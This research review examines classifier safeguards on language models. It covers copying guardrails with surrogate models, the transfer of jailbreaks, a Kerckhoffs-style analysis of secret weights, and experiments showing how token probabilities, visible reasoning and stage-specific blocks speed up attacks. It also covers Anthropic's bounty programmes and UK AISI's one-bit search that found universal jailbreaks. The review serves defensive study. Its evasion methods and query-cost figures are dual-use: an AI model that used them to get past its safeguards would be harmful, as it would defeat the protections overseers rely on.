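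Yao, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack*, claim to have copied the safeguards of ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen3 for less than $85 in fees. They trained an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters on scores the hosted services gave its responses, focusing on prompts where the copy and the original disagreed. On a multiple-choice test about ethical values, the copies matched the originals' rules at a rate above 0.92.

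Yao and colleagues' method doesn't separate model refusals from classifier blocks. They prompted each chat service to score the copy's responses, so the copy learned the judgements the whole service gives when asked, which may differ from a hidden classifier's. The copies were also much less safe than the originals. On jailbreak prompts, Llama Guard gave ChatGPT's responses an average toxicity score of 0.025 and the copy's 0.201. The researchers also tested whether a copy trained on one dataset worked on another, which is different from testing whether inputs that fool the copy also fool the original.

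### Which attacks transfer

Recent results on transfer vary widely. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) altered safe images so that guard models would flag them, the reverse of a jailbreak. With access to a model's weights, the attack succeeded 75.6% to 85.9% of the time. The same images fooled other guard models only 0.7% to 3.7% of the time. The paper attributes the drop to the models' different image encoders, since a change tuned to one encoder has little effect on another.

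*Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (2025) reports a similar result for text. Attacks computed on four small toxicity classifiers worked on Llama Guard 2 only 1.8% to 3.1% of the time when the text came from a dataset of rude comments, partly because Llama Guard's categories don't cover ordinary rudeness. The rate was 8% to 15% on a dataset of hate speech, which the categories do cover. So a surrogate is more useful if it flags roughly the same content as the hidden classifier.

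Rewrites that a person might have produced transfer far better. *EvoHarmBench* (2026) developed general strategies for rewording harmful text against one moderation model, then tested 1,000 of the final rewrites from each, unchanged, on other models. Between 48.7% and 55.4% succeeded, roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the success rate on the original target. The likely reason is that these rewrites exploit gaps in understanding shared by moderation models trained on similar data, whereas a computed change to pixels exploits the details of one network.

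Attackers can also use a surrogate model without transferring a finished attack from it. *Bypassing LLM Guardrails* (2025) reports that they can use an open model offline to rank which words matter most to a detector, and that this ranking raised their success rate against hidden detectors. The tests covered six protection systems, including Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield.

Some evasions need neither gradients nor surrogate models. *Old Tricks, New Models* (2026) sent about 600,000 queries to three commercial image-moderation services, using seven simple transformations not tailored to the underlying models. The researchers found weaknesses at more than one provider and advise against relying on such services as the only barrier. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten public guard models on 1,445 prompts.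 The best overall, Qwen3Guard-8B, correctly classified 91.0% of prompts from public benchmarks but only 33.8% of new ones. Young suspects that the benchmark prompts had leaked into the training data.

Some evidence points the other way. *SelfGrader* (2026) reports that an automated search against Llama Guard, aimed at making its "safe" verdict more likely, gained little over existing jailbreak prompts. Llama Guard may be hard to search, or this search may have been weak. Masked gradients looked like robustness because of the same ambiguity.

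These studies mostly use open-weight classifiers to represent hidden ones, and the choice of classifier matters. *CorrectGuard* (2026) uses three open-weight classifiers to test a method for predicting when a hidden classifier is wrong, and reports that the three differ substantially in accuracy. A company's private classifier could be more or less accurate than all three.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

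Security engineers have argued about secrets like these since the nineteenth century. In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published a two-part article on military ciphers in the *Journal des sciences militaires* that listed six requirements for a good system. Under three of them, the system must be impossible to break in practice, if not in theory. It must not depend on secrecy, and must be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. Its users must also be able to remember the key without notes and change it whenever they like.

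In its modern form, Kerckhoffs's principle is that a system should be secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. The mathematician Claude Shannon shortened it to "the enemy knows the system". Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder included it among their design principles for computers in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), because a key or password is easier to protect than a whole mechanism. Many people know how a system works, and some of them leave or talk. Few people need to know a key, and it can be replaced in minutes, while redesigning the system takes months.

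The principle doesn't forbid keeping the design secret as well. It says that security shouldn't depend on it.

### Are a classifier's weights a key?

Defenders of hidden classifiers can argue that these classifiers already satisfy the principle. Sharma and colleagues published how Anthropic built its streaming classifier, but Anthropic kept the weights secret. On this view, the architecture and training method are the design, which attackers may know, and the weights are the key. Companies can guard the weights much as they guard other keys, and an attacker who knows the design still can't compute the gradient without the weights.

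One reply is that a good key is random, so an attacker who knows the design learns nothing about the key. Weights come from training, and someone who repeats a published method on similar data will get different weights that behave similarly. Unlike a cryptographic key, which decrypts nothing if it is only 90% right, a surrogate that agrees with the original 90% of the time can be quite useful. The *EvoHarmBench* rewrites kept about two-thirds or more of their success on models the attackers had never queried.

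Attackers also don't need to recover the weights. They need only one input that gets through, and there may be a great many. Getting past a well-designed cipher is nearly the same as recovering its key, but the tests with simple image transformations show that this isn't true of a classifier.

Defenders can answer that cryptography is the wrong standard, since no classifier meets it. Security also includes locks and alarms, which only have to make a break-in take more effort than the attacker will put in. By that standard, hiding the weights helps. It meant an attacker needed 1,200,000 queries that a provider could have monitored, instead of 16,000 predictions and 16,000 backward passes run in private. That protection can weaken as attacks improve, though. Within a few years, successors to the Boundary Attack cut the number of queries by a factor of ten to a thousand.

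### Three questions for any secret

Kerckhoffs's requirements suggest three questions that separate a good secret from mere obscurity.

1. Does the protection survive publication of the design? This is his rule about enemy hands.
2. Can the defender replace the secret cheaply once it is lost? This is his rule that users must be able to change the key.
3. Does each failed guess bring the attacker closer? A system that is impossible to break in practice can't leak its key a little at a time.

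| Secret | Survives publication of the design? | Cheap to replace? | Does a failed guess help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A long random password | Yes | Yes | Hardly. It rules out one possibility. |
| The weights of a private classifier | Partly. Attackers can train something similar. | No. Replacement means retraining and retesting. | Yes, near the boundary. |
| The threshold | Yes, if the scores stay hidden | Yes, but moving it blocks more harmless requests or fewer harmful ones | Yes. Binary search finds it quickly. |
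| Which published classifier a service uses | No. The name gives away the weights. | Fairly, but there are few to choose from | Yes. It shortens the list. |

Retraining is a more complicated remedy than the table can show. A new password has nothing in common with the old one, but a retrained classifier usually shares most of its training data with its predecessor, so some old jailbreaks may still work. But the provider can also add jailbreaks it has discovered to the training data, which has no equivalent in changing a password. Yao and colleagues recommend safeguards that keep changing, so that a copy goes out of date while the attacker is still training it.

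A secret that does badly on the third question can still be worth having if the defender limits the number of guesses. A thief with a computer could try all 10,000 possible four-digit bank PINs in an instant, but the bank's machine keeps the card after three wrong attempts, which gives the thief a 0.03% chance. The protection comes from the limit, which everybody knows about. For a classifier, the equivalent is a ban after enough flags.

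## Experiments that vary what a language model reveals

A limit on guesses protects a classifier only if attackers need more guesses than the limit allows. Kaneko and Baldwin attacked the same language models while varying how much of each reply the attacker could see, and measured how the number of guesses needed changed.

### The set-up

The researchers tested seven models. Six have public weights: three sizes of OLMo 2, from the Allen Institute for AI, two of Meta's Llama 4 models, and DeepSeek-R1, although the paper calls R1 closed. The seventh is GPT-4o mini, a closed model that the paper labels "GPT-4".

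One of the attacks' three goals involved unlearning, which alters a model so that it can no longer reproduce a particular text.

| Goal | Material | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|
| Extract a hidden system prompt | 1,000 test prompts from a public collection | The extracted text scored at least 0.80 on ROUGE-L, a measure of word-sequence overlap that runs from 0 to 1 |
| Get a harmful answer (a jailbreak) | AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests | OpenAI's automatic moderation service flagged the reply in any category |
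| Recover unlearned text | 1,000 Wikibooks pages, with only the title supplied | The recovered page scored at least 0.80 on ROUGE-L |

Kaneko and Baldwin list GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-R1 as targets for the jailbreaks only.

In the four settings, the attacker saw the model's answer alone, the answer with token probabilities (the probability the model assigned to each word or word fragment), the answer with the model's written reasoning, or all three. An attack stopped when it succeeded or reached 2,000 queries.

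### A thousand queries, a hundred, a few dozen

Attackers who saw only the model's answer needed about a thousand queries. Seeing token probabilities cut this to about a hundred, and seeing the model's reasoning cut it to a few dozen.

These rounded figures come from the paper's abstract and cover all the models and goals together. In the paper's conclusion, the median jailbreak went from "thousands" of queries to tens, and MBZUAI's article also gives thousands. But no attack could use more than 2,000 queries, so the abstract's figures fit the design better. The cap probably lowers the measured number of queries for attackers who see only the answer. An attack that would have succeeded after 10,000 queries either counts as 2,000 or drops out of the average, and both lower the result. The true gap between the answer alone and the settings that reveal more could therefore be larger than tenfold.

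Kaneko and Baldwin also varied how randomly the models chose their words. Making the replies more predictable reduced the estimated information per reply and raised the number of queries, at every level of disclosure. Their data fit an inverse relationship, in which halving the information doubles the queries, although they call the rise exponential. The experiment suggests that variation in refusals from one attempt to the next helps attackers more than the added noise hinders them.

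### Attackers who don't use the replies

Two of the attack methods were adaptive, meaning that each query depended on earlier replies. A third, non-adaptive method tried one rewording of the starting request after another, regardless of the replies.

For each model, Kaneko and Baldwin plotted the number of queries against the estimated information per reply, both on logarithmic scales, and fitted a straight line. A slope of −1 means doubling the information halves the queries, and a slope of 0 means the information makes no difference. The p-values in the table are from a test of whether the adaptive slope differs from −1, and a value below 0.05 would conventionally count as statistically significant.

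| Model | Slope, adaptive attacks | p-value | Slope, non-adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | −1.00 | 0.978 | −0.32 |
| OLMo 2 13B | −1.03 | 0.854 | −0.22 |
| OLMo 2 32B | −0.98 | 0.881 | 0.04 |
| Llama 4 Scout | −0.98 | 0.230 | 0.11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.97 | 0.393 | 0.13 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −1.03 | 0.039 | 0.24 |
| GPT-4o mini | −1.01 | 0.459 | 0.26 |

The non-adaptive attacks needed far more queries than the adaptive ones, and revealing token probabilities had no effect because these attacks never used them. Some of the difference in queries may come from the quality of the methods rather than the feedback. Comparing one adaptive method across disclosure settings avoids that problem, and that comparison produced the slopes near −1.

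Hiding feedback slows only the attackers who would have used it. Someone who copies jailbreaks from a forum and tries each in turn is unaffected when a provider replaces refusals with a bare notice.

### How far to trust the measurements

Kaneko and Baldwin write that none of the seven adaptive slopes differs significantly from −1, but their table gives p = 0.039 for DeepSeek-R1. This exception is probably harmless. Each p-value in the table is the smallest from that model's separate regressions, and there were between 17 and 21 regressions across all the models. If every true slope were exactly −1, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would still be around 60%. DeepSeek-R1's slope of −1.03 is also very close to the prediction, so the error in the summary does little to weaken the finding.

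The horizontal axis raises more doubts, because nobody can observe the information in a reply directly. Kaneko and Baldwin estimated it by training a small neural network to detect the relationship between replies and success labels. They used three standard methods and kept the highest result. All three aim at a lower bound, so the true value may be higher. They call this choice conservative, but a provider would want an upper bound, because if the replies leak more than estimated, the attacker's minimum number of queries is lower than the paper's plots show.

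Even large errors in the estimates can leave the slopes almost unchanged. If every estimate were half the true value, the line would move sideways but keep its slope. Random errors would normally pull the slope towards 0, so slopes this close to −1 suggest that such errors were small compared with the differences between settings.

Kaneko and Baldwin's definitions don't settle what the information is about. They define the success label as a function of the model's reply, and the attacker sees the whole answer in every setting. If the label describes that answer, the answer determines it, and token probabilities and reasoning could add no information. Yet the paper reports that they add about half a bit per query. One explanation is that the network found the label easier to predict from richer input. Another is that the label describes how the attack eventually turned out. An early reply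 may well only partly determine that label, so the extra signals could help predict it.

One of the adaptive methods is a version of Greedy Coordinate Gradient that, according to the appendix, uses no gradients, since GPT-4o mini's are private. It searches over candidate tokens and ranks them by how likely they make the model accept the request. It estimates this likelihood from token probabilities where the attacker can see them and from repeated sampling otherwise.

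The appendix describes testing every candidate token at each position, but the vocabulary of a modern language model has around 100,000 tokens or more. At one query per candidate, a single position would take at least fifty times the cap of 2,000. So either the search tried a small fraction of the candidates, or each reported query covers more than one request. If each query covers several requests, the figures of a thousand, a hundred and a few dozen understate the traffic a provider would see, at least for this method.

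Two other choices affect what the results mean for jailbreaks:

- The moderation service flags text for its subject matter. A vague reply about violence can count as a success without helping anyone do anything. Each success also concerns one request, which is a much lower bar than a universal jailbreak.
- GPT-4o mini and the OLMo 2 models wrote out their reasoning because the prompt told them to think step by step. The paper doesn't say whether they also reasoned this way in the settings without visible reasoning. If they didn't, the comparison changed how the model worked as well as what the attacker saw, and either could explain the drop in queries.

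### A bare block was not among the settings

Even the least revealing setting gave the attacker the model's full answer, including the wording of any refusal, so applying the results to a classifier that returns only "blocked" is an extrapolation. Because a bare block can't reveal more than a reply that includes the same verdict, the inverse relationship between information revealed and queries needed predicts that an attack would take at least as many queries, but not how many more.

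Kaneko and Baldwin's figures allow a rough estimate of how much information the answer alone revealed. If half a bit of extra information cuts the number of queries tenfold, and queries are inversely proportional to information, then the answer alone must have revealed about 0.06 bits, since 0.06 + 0.5 is roughly ten times 0.06. If the cut is thirtyfold, the estimate is about 0.02 bits. These estimates overlap with the most a yes-or-no signal can carry at block rates of 99% to 99.9%. The wording of the answers may have added almost nothing beyond the fact of refusal, in which case removing it would hinder an attacker little, or it may have supplied most of the information.

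The UK AI Security Institute's attack on deployed classifiers needed at least 660,000 queries with block-only feedback. That result doesn't fill this gap, because the attack had a different target and a more demanding goal, and there was no parallel run with richer feedback.

MBZUAI adds that real services have side channels, such as response time and caching, which the experiment didn't capture. Other researchers have reused the framework without testing it again. *Spore* (2026), a paper on extracting private data from language models, uses the speed at which an attack's error falls to measure the information in each reply. This assumes Kaneko and Baldwin's simpler formula, so the results can't confirm the formula.

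### Scores compared with yes-or-no answers

Experiments on other kinds of model come closer to the one-bit case because they remove the numbers and leave something like a verdict, but their results are mixed.

*VisualJevBench* (2026) covers models that return structured decisions about images, along with probabilities and scores. Removing the numerical feedback from an automated attack, while keeping the same query budget, lowered its success rate by 12 percentage points on average, though the attack remained usable. This was the largest drop from removing any single part of the attack. The full version needed 7.2 queries per image, while versions with a part missing needed between 10.5 and 13.6.

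*JevBreak* (2026) reports much larger differences on models that choose among fixed answers and return a probability for each. The attacker wanted the model to give a particular answer. When that answer started with a probability below 0.01 and another had at least 0.99, the attacker had no visible progress to follow, and the success rate fell from 62% to 26% on one model, from 60% to 11% on another and from 70% to 47% on a third. It barely changed on a fourth, gpt-6-luna (89% and 88%), because the attack often succeeded in the opening round, before it needed any guidance.

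The drop on the first three models probably overstates the value of the signal. A model that is 99% sure of another answer is likely to be harder to move, whatever the attacker can see. The paper sorted existing attacks by their starting point instead of hiding the probabilities at random, so the attacks that lacked a signal were probably also the harder ones. It also didn't test an attacker who sees only the chosen answer.

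In *What Response Marginals Miss* (2026), extra feedback made almost no difference to how often a search found a backdoor, a hidden trigger planted in a classifier. One version of the search learned only whether each input produced the attacker's target category, while the other learned which category each input produced. With the largest query budgets, the search found one type of backdoor in 104 of 120 runs with yes-or-no feedback and 107 of 120 with full labels. It found a second type in 10 runs with yes-or-no feedback and 9 with full labels, and it never found the third type.

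According to the paper, the best possible attacker can always ignore extra information, so richer feedback can't raise the minimum number of queries. But a particular search method may fail to use that feedback. Kaneko and Baldwin's non-adaptive attacks are the extreme case, and many real attackers may also fail to use it.

### Refusals and visible reasoning as guidance

Researchers have paid less attention to the wording of refusals than to scores. In *Proactive Defense Against LLM Jailbreak*, Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2025) studied attacks that rewrote the request after each refusal. Of the attacks that eventually got past an input filter, 12% succeeded on the first attempt and all had succeeded by the fifth.

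The 100% figure is true by construction because the sample contains only successful attacks. Of those successes, 44% came on the fourth attempt. If every attempt had the same chance of success, the first would account for the most successes, because fewer attacks are still running at each later step. Later requests were therefore probably better than earlier ones, as expected if the attacker learns from failure. But the experiment had no version in which the attacker received only a bare notice, so the attacker may have learned from the wording of the refusals or just from the fact that the last request failed. The refusals also came from a separate filter, so this report defines them as classifier blocks worded as refusals.

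Visible reasoning can be more useful to an attacker, because the reasoning a model shows while deciding whether to answer may include the rule it is applying. *Weakest Link in the Chain* (2025) cites case studies in which exposed reasoning revealed policy or patterns that an attacker could exploit. According to *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (2025), H-CoT, an attack that Kuo and colleagues published in 2025, exploited visible safety reasoning to cut refusal rates from 98% to below 2%.

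*Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* also cites conflicting evidence on whether reasoning makes models safer. In one study, attacks succeeded 35% of the time against DeepSeek-R1 and 39% of the time against a version without reasoning. Another study found reasoning models consistently safer with their reasoning switched off. The paper suggests that studies finding harm tend to use attacks designed for reasoning models, while those finding a benefit use general ones. Both studies compare models that reason with models that don't. Providers need to know whether the same reasoning does more harm when users can read it, and of the experiments here, only Kaneko and Baldwin's addresses that.

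Providers have already hidden much of this signal. OpenAI has shown users summaries in place of raw reasoning since it released o1, its first reasoning model, in 2024. Anthropic displayed the full reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, then moved to summaries with the Claude 4 models that May. The few-dozen figure therefore describes a level of disclosure that these services no longer offer for their main models. A summary can still reveal which rule the model considered, but none of these studies measured how much summaries reveal.

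### Knowing which stage blocked the query

McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025; AAAI 2026) report in *STACK* that their staged attack succeeded on 71% of harmful requests when the attacker could tell which stage had blocked a query, and that an attack transferred from a surrogate system succeeded on 33%.

It is tempting to read the 38-point gap as the value of knowing the stage. But the two attacks differed in much more than that:

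- The 71% attack learned from the target's own yes-or-no decisions. The 33% attack learned from the numerical scores of a surrogate.
- They used different training data and ran for different lengths of time. The researchers spent 507 hours of computing on a high-end graphics processor on the first, at a cost of about $1,000, and 15 hours on the second, at about $30.
- To save time, the researchers chose the best transferred candidates by testing them against the target's individual components. An attacker who can't tell the stages apart has no way to do this. McKenzie and colleagues say that such an attacker could test candidates against the whole system instead, but they didn't run that version.

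With a larger budget, the transferred attack might have done better than 33%, so part of the gap may not be due to the signal. But without the component tests it might have done worse, which would have widened the gap. The 71% is the best result from four finished attacks, which varied considerably.

To test whether this signal helps attackers, an experiment would run the same attack twice with the same budget, once when the attacker can see which stage blocked each request and once when every stage gives an identical reply. Existing results make McKenzie and colleagues' advice about uniform rejections plausible, but they don't show how many attacks following it would stop.

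## Tests of classifiers guarding deployed models

None of these laboratory experiments showed a bare block to someone trying to get past a working safeguard. The closest evidence comes from tests in which people and programs attacked Anthropic's and OpenAI's classifiers. Those tests didn't vary the feedback attackers received, so they can't isolate the effect of hiding it, but they do show how many hours and queries it took to get past classifiers like those on real services.

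### The 2025 prototype

Anthropic began with a two-month, invitation-only bounty programme that paid up to $15,000 per report. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people, of whom 183 took an active part. Participants had to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons while classifiers checked its input and output. An automated grader compared each answer with answers from a version of the model without safeguards, and passed those that scored at least half as well.

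Participants filed 113 reports. None passed all ten questions, and nine passed more than six. When the team required answers as detailed as the unguarded model's, no report passed more than five, and the best participant passed six across all their reports combined.

The passing answers were often less useful than their scores suggest. Many participants did best by asking vaguer questions or drawing out very long replies, so that the answers happened to contain items on the grader's checklist. Sharma and colleagues concluded that grading was the weakest part of the set-up and that participants had targeted it.

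They also used the best participant's results to explain why partial success matters less than it seems. If an attacker has an independent 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step of a ten-step project, the attacker gets detailed answers to all ten steps only 0.6% of the time. The team presents this calculation only as an illustration, and it probably exaggerates the protection because real attackers can retry failed questions or find some steps elsewhere.

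The team describes the effort as over 3,000 hours, the cautious end of its estimate. Its mean estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The calculation relied on participants' own reports of their time, which may be too high.

Participants learned much more than whether a query was blocked. The team explained the system's architecture to them, and they could read whatever the model wrote. After filing a report, they learned which answers had passed and could resubmit once. Blocks didn't end anyone's participation. The team counted people as active only if they had made at least 15 queries and triggered at least three classifier blocks, so it treated blocks as a sign of serious effort.

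The biggest weakness of the result is that the system refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, too much for anyone to deploy it. A later version covering the same subjects refused about 1.74% and did better on a sample of the same attacks, but the participants never had a chance to adapt to it.

### The public demonstration

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with eight questions about chemical weapons. Sharma and colleagues counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work. One participant, a team of two, found a universal jailbreak, a different outcome from the prototype test, which took a similar number of hours.

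No one passed all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. One used a universal jailbreak. Another used a borderline one, since they had to supply parts of an answer and substantially change the prompt for some questions. The other two got detailed answers to all eight questions, but not with a strategy that met the contest's definition of universal.

The feedback was even more generous than in the prototype test. Participants learned immediately from an automated grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas someone who wanted to make a weapon would have to test the instructions. The grader made some mistakes, but Anthropic estimates that correcting them would have changed the outcome of only 0.26% of submissions.

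Being flagged had no consequences that would have slowed an attacker down. Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week so that participants could study a fixed target. It points out that on a real service it could investigate users who repeatedly set off the classifiers, and update the classifiers once it found a weakness. The company's account doesn't describe the notice participants saw when they were blocked.

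### The 2026 successor

Further testing found two weaknesses in the original design, which had one classifier for requests and another for replies. Attackers could scatter a harmful request through innocent-looking material, or have the model disguise its reply so that it looked harmless to a classifier that hadn't seen the request. Such disguises also made the model less accurate. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of a set of graduate-level science questions correctly in normal use, but 49% under one such attack and 32.3% under another.

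*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Sharma et al., 2026) describes a series of replacement systems. The first was an exchange classifier, which evaluates each reply together with the request. The next added a first-stage classifier that needed less compute and passed only suspicious exchanges on to the exchange classifier. In the final system, a linear probe did this screening and also contributed to the final score. The team ran a bounty programme against each system, with eight questions and rewards of up to $35,000. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got more than five of the eight questions answered in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give, and as a universal jailbreak if it did so for all eight.

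| System | Queries by testers | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks in the bounty programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4, after 27 hours on average |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1, after 100 hours |
| Two-stage system | 569,000 | 5 | None |
| Final system with probe | 198,000 | 1, after 30 hours | None |

The final system withstood an estimated 1,736 hours of testing. This is encouraging, but testers found too few vulnerabilities for the result to show much on its own. If the final system had been no better than the first one in the table, testers would have found an average of 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries, and one or none about 12% of the time. They would also have had about a one-in-three chance of finding no universal jailbreak. If the final system had been only as good as the two-stage system, they would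 have found one vulnerability or none 48% of the time.

Anthropic also changed the test conditions for the last two systems, replacing four of the questions, giving testers sample questions with the grading criteria, and raising the rewards for universal attacks. These changes should have made the later tests harder to withstand, which counts in favour of the newer systems.

Several months of paid human testing in the bounty programme found no universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system. Experts working outside the programme did find some, with substantial effort and automated tools.

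Sharma and colleagues don't report what testers saw when the successor systems stopped them, or whether they were penalised. The way they counted queries suggests there was no penalty. They included only queries from testers who had more than 5% of their requests refused by the classifiers, to exclude people using the programme for free access to Claude. On a normal account, that refusal rate would be suspicious. For the final two systems, access didn't use up testers' credits, so a failed attempt took only time.

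Anthropic also ran the final system on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a shadow deployment, which normally means that a system judges exchanges without changing what users receive. It refused 0.05% of queries. Anthropic describes this as an 87% drop from the original classifiers, which had raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points. But that increase was about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000 and wasn't statistically significant. The 2026 paper's own version of the older design refused 0.073% of production traffic, and compared with that rate, the drop is about a third.

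The probe flagged about 5.5% of traffic for the second stage, and only about one in 110 of the flagged exchanges ended in a refusal. A provider that keeps the probe's scores can therefore identify many more suspicious exchanges than its users could infer from the refusals.

### An automated search with one bit per query

UK AISI's February 2026 search used only a one-bit signal and found universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's classifiers (660,000 queries, $330) and OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5 (800,000 queries, $210).

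Anthropic confirmed that the attack would have met the standard for a universal jailbreak in its bounty programme. OpenAI confirmed that it was the first automated attack it knew of to beat the GPT-5 classifier without starting from jailbreaks that people had written. The institute graded answers to unseen questions on biological misuse by checking for specific technical details:

- Against Anthropic's system, the average score rose from 0% to 25.5%, and to 68% once the researchers added basic prompting strategies.
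- Against GPT-5, the average was 75.6%.
- The best of 50 attempts at each question did better, with averages of 80.4% for Anthropic (with the added prompting) and 94.3% for OpenAI. A novice couldn't take full advantage of this, because picking the best of 50 answers requires knowing what a good one looks like.

The finding shows, in line with the theory, that limiting attackers to a one-bit signal is not enough to defeat automated search. The search needed a feasible number of queries against classifiers that nobody outside the companies can inspect. Participants in the public demonstration averaged about 81 chats an hour, and at that pace a person would need around 8,100 hours to send 660,000 queries.

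The main reason the finding may not apply to ordinary attackers is that the experiment's accounts were exempt from bans. OpenAI's classifier would probably have flagged an ordinary account often enough to get it banned, and the $210 doesn't include the cost of replacing accounts. So the experiment shows that the signal contained enough information for the search to succeed, but not that someone with ordinary accounts could have collected it.

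The $330 and $210 figures also exclude the months spent inventing the method. A researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it, even with the institute's help. According to the institute, Anthropic designed its classifiers to resist less skilled attackers, who might have smaller query budgets and struggle to implement such an attack. The institute also reports that random search failed completely even against basic classifiers, so hiding the signal still seems to stop a naive program.

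The institute has withheld the attack text, the code and some details of the method. This makes the attack harder for attackers to copy but also harder for outside researchers to check, although the companies' confirmations partly make up for that. The secrecy is clearly protection by obscurity, because other people could rediscover the method. They also now know that the search can succeed, which the institute's researchers didn't know when they started.

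Both companies have since developed countermeasures against this attack, so the query counts describe the classifiers before those changes. The institute doesn't specify in its announcement which generation of Anthropic's classifiers it attacked or how well the countermeasures work. It expects that improving the classifiers alone may not be enough, and also recommends batch-level monitoring.

The search only had to evade the classifier, because the researchers got past the model's own refusals with a basic jailbreak that a person had found. They describe such jailbreaks as much easier to develop than attacks on the classifiers.

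### How much longer classifiers take to beat

Two of Anthropic's tests compared refusals and classifiers on the same prompts. The first used a random 10% of the queries from the prototype bounty programme. Sharma and colleagues found that 16% succeeded against a model with no refusal training and 14% against one that had it. An input classifier reduced the 14% to 2%, and adding an output classifier reduced it to 0.5%. Refusal training therefore stopped about an eighth of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, and the two classifiers together stopped about 96% of the rest.

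That probably understates what refusals can do. Participants were attacking the complete system, so they would have kept any wording that got past the model and changed it until it also got past the classifiers. The sample would then contain many prompts that the model accepts and the classifiers block. The 16% is also low because participants often changed the meaning of the question to avoid a block, so the answers they got weren't harmful enough to count.

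The second test used 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts against an improved version. Refusals alone let 86% succeed, and adding classifiers cut this to 4.4%. This comparison also favours the classifiers somewhat, because the prompts included many of the most effective known attacks on language models, and the team set the classifiers' thresholds to catch as many prompts in its jailbreak dataset as possible without too many false alarms.

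Outside testers have reported a similar gap, measured in hours. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) described how long the UK institute's red team took to find universal jailbreaks for leading models. In 2026, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* estimated the dollar cost of attacks on newer models.

| What differed | Easiest | Hardest |
|---|---|---|
| Type of request, same model | 10 minutes (other harmful requests) | 5 hours (biological misuse) |
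| Release date, six months apart | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| Provider, recent models | 30 minutes | 5 hours |
| Model, 2026 leaderboard | $58 | Over $14,000 |

The first row is the most useful because the testers, the provider and the model stayed the same. Davies attributes the thirtyfold difference to the company focusing its investment on a narrow set of biological requests. That investment can include extra training for the model as well as separate classifiers, so some of the difference may come from better refusals.

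The second row matches the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, in which the expert effort needed to find a jailbreak for biological misuse rose 40-fold between the two models. However, the testers beat the earlier model in ten minutes by applying a public attack they already knew, which had taken longer to invent. The difference in the effort needed to discover the attacks was probably smaller than 40-fold.

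Davies found little sign that refusals improve simply because models get smarter. In a competition the institute ran with the security company Gray Swan, a model's score on a science benchmark accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attacks. That makes it less likely that newer models will close the gap without deliberate work by their developers.

The leaderboard's testers found no universal jailbreak in the two strongest models. FAR.AI estimates that finding one with its method would probably cost an attacker more than $14,000, but warns that this doesn't certify that the models are safe. Its figures assume a low-effort attacker, and some jailbreaks that worked on other models used material anyone could find online in about fifteen minutes. The leaderboard compares models, so it doesn't show how much of the 240-fold gap is due to classifiers.

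These comparisons don't establish whether classifiers are harder to beat because they reveal less or because they are better at recognising harmful exchanges. Anthropic trained its classifiers on large numbers of disguised requests, and the newer ones can read the request and the reply together. The prototype's participants saw the model's text and learned which of their answers had passed, yet they still didn't find a universal jailbreak. That suggests accuracy accounts for much of the difference, at least for a classifier that refused 44% of ordinary traffic. Separating the two explanations would require a test in which the same classifier gives some attackers a bare notice and others a reasoned explanation.

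### What a test with a deadline can show

A test that ends without a universal jailbreak puts a limit on how easy such jailbreaks are to find. Suppose each of N independent attempts has probability p of finding one. The chance that they all fail is (1−p)^N, which falls below 5% once p exceeds roughly 3/N. Finding none in the 198,000 attempts on Anthropic's final system is therefore still consistent with a true rate of 1 in 66,000. At that rate, an attacker who sent 660,000 queries would expect to find ten.

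The limit is weaker still because real attempts aren't independent. People learn from their failures, and a good search program gets closer with each step, so the success rate can stay near zero for a long time and then rise quickly. If Anthropic had ended its public demonstration after five days, it would have reported that nobody passed all eight questions, but four participants had done so two days later. A test's result also depends on the effort it attracts, and the larger prizes that Anthropic announced only on the third day may have helped.

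Bounty hunters also stop for different reasons than a determined attacker would. The prototype programme paid them once an answer reached half the detail of an unguarded model's answer, but a real attacker might keep going to get the rest. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that stronger incentives might have produced stronger attacks. One successful attacker can publish a universal jailbreak for everyone else to use, so the best tester's result matters more than the average tester's.

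Human testing is still good at finding kinds of failure that developers hadn't thought of. Human testers found the disguised requests and replies that led Anthropic to replace its first design, and they have also exposed bugs in the surrounding software that let attackers through. A successful attack proves that the system has a weakness, while the value of a failed attack as evidence depends on how capable the attacker was.

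In some ways the tests were harder on the classifiers than real use would be. Depending on the test, participants knew how the system worked, had the criteria for grading sample answers, or attacked classifiers that stayed the same all week. Most importantly, they kept their access no matter how often the classifiers blocked them. A patient automated attacker on an ordinary account wouldn't have that advantage, so the results can't show how far such an attacker would get once a provider started closing accounts.

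## What deployed services show when they stop a request

Unlike ordinary customers, the testers in those experiments had arrangements with the companies. Customers see only what a provider puts in its notices and in its API, the interface through which developers' programs use a model. By 2026, this often included more than whether a request was blocked.

### What comes back

When the generating model declines a request, the developer usually gets ordinary text with nothing marking it as a refusal. Classifier blocks look different at each company. The table shows what a developer sees, based on 2026 documentation for Anthropic and OpenAI and on how Google's and Microsoft's services worked in 2025.

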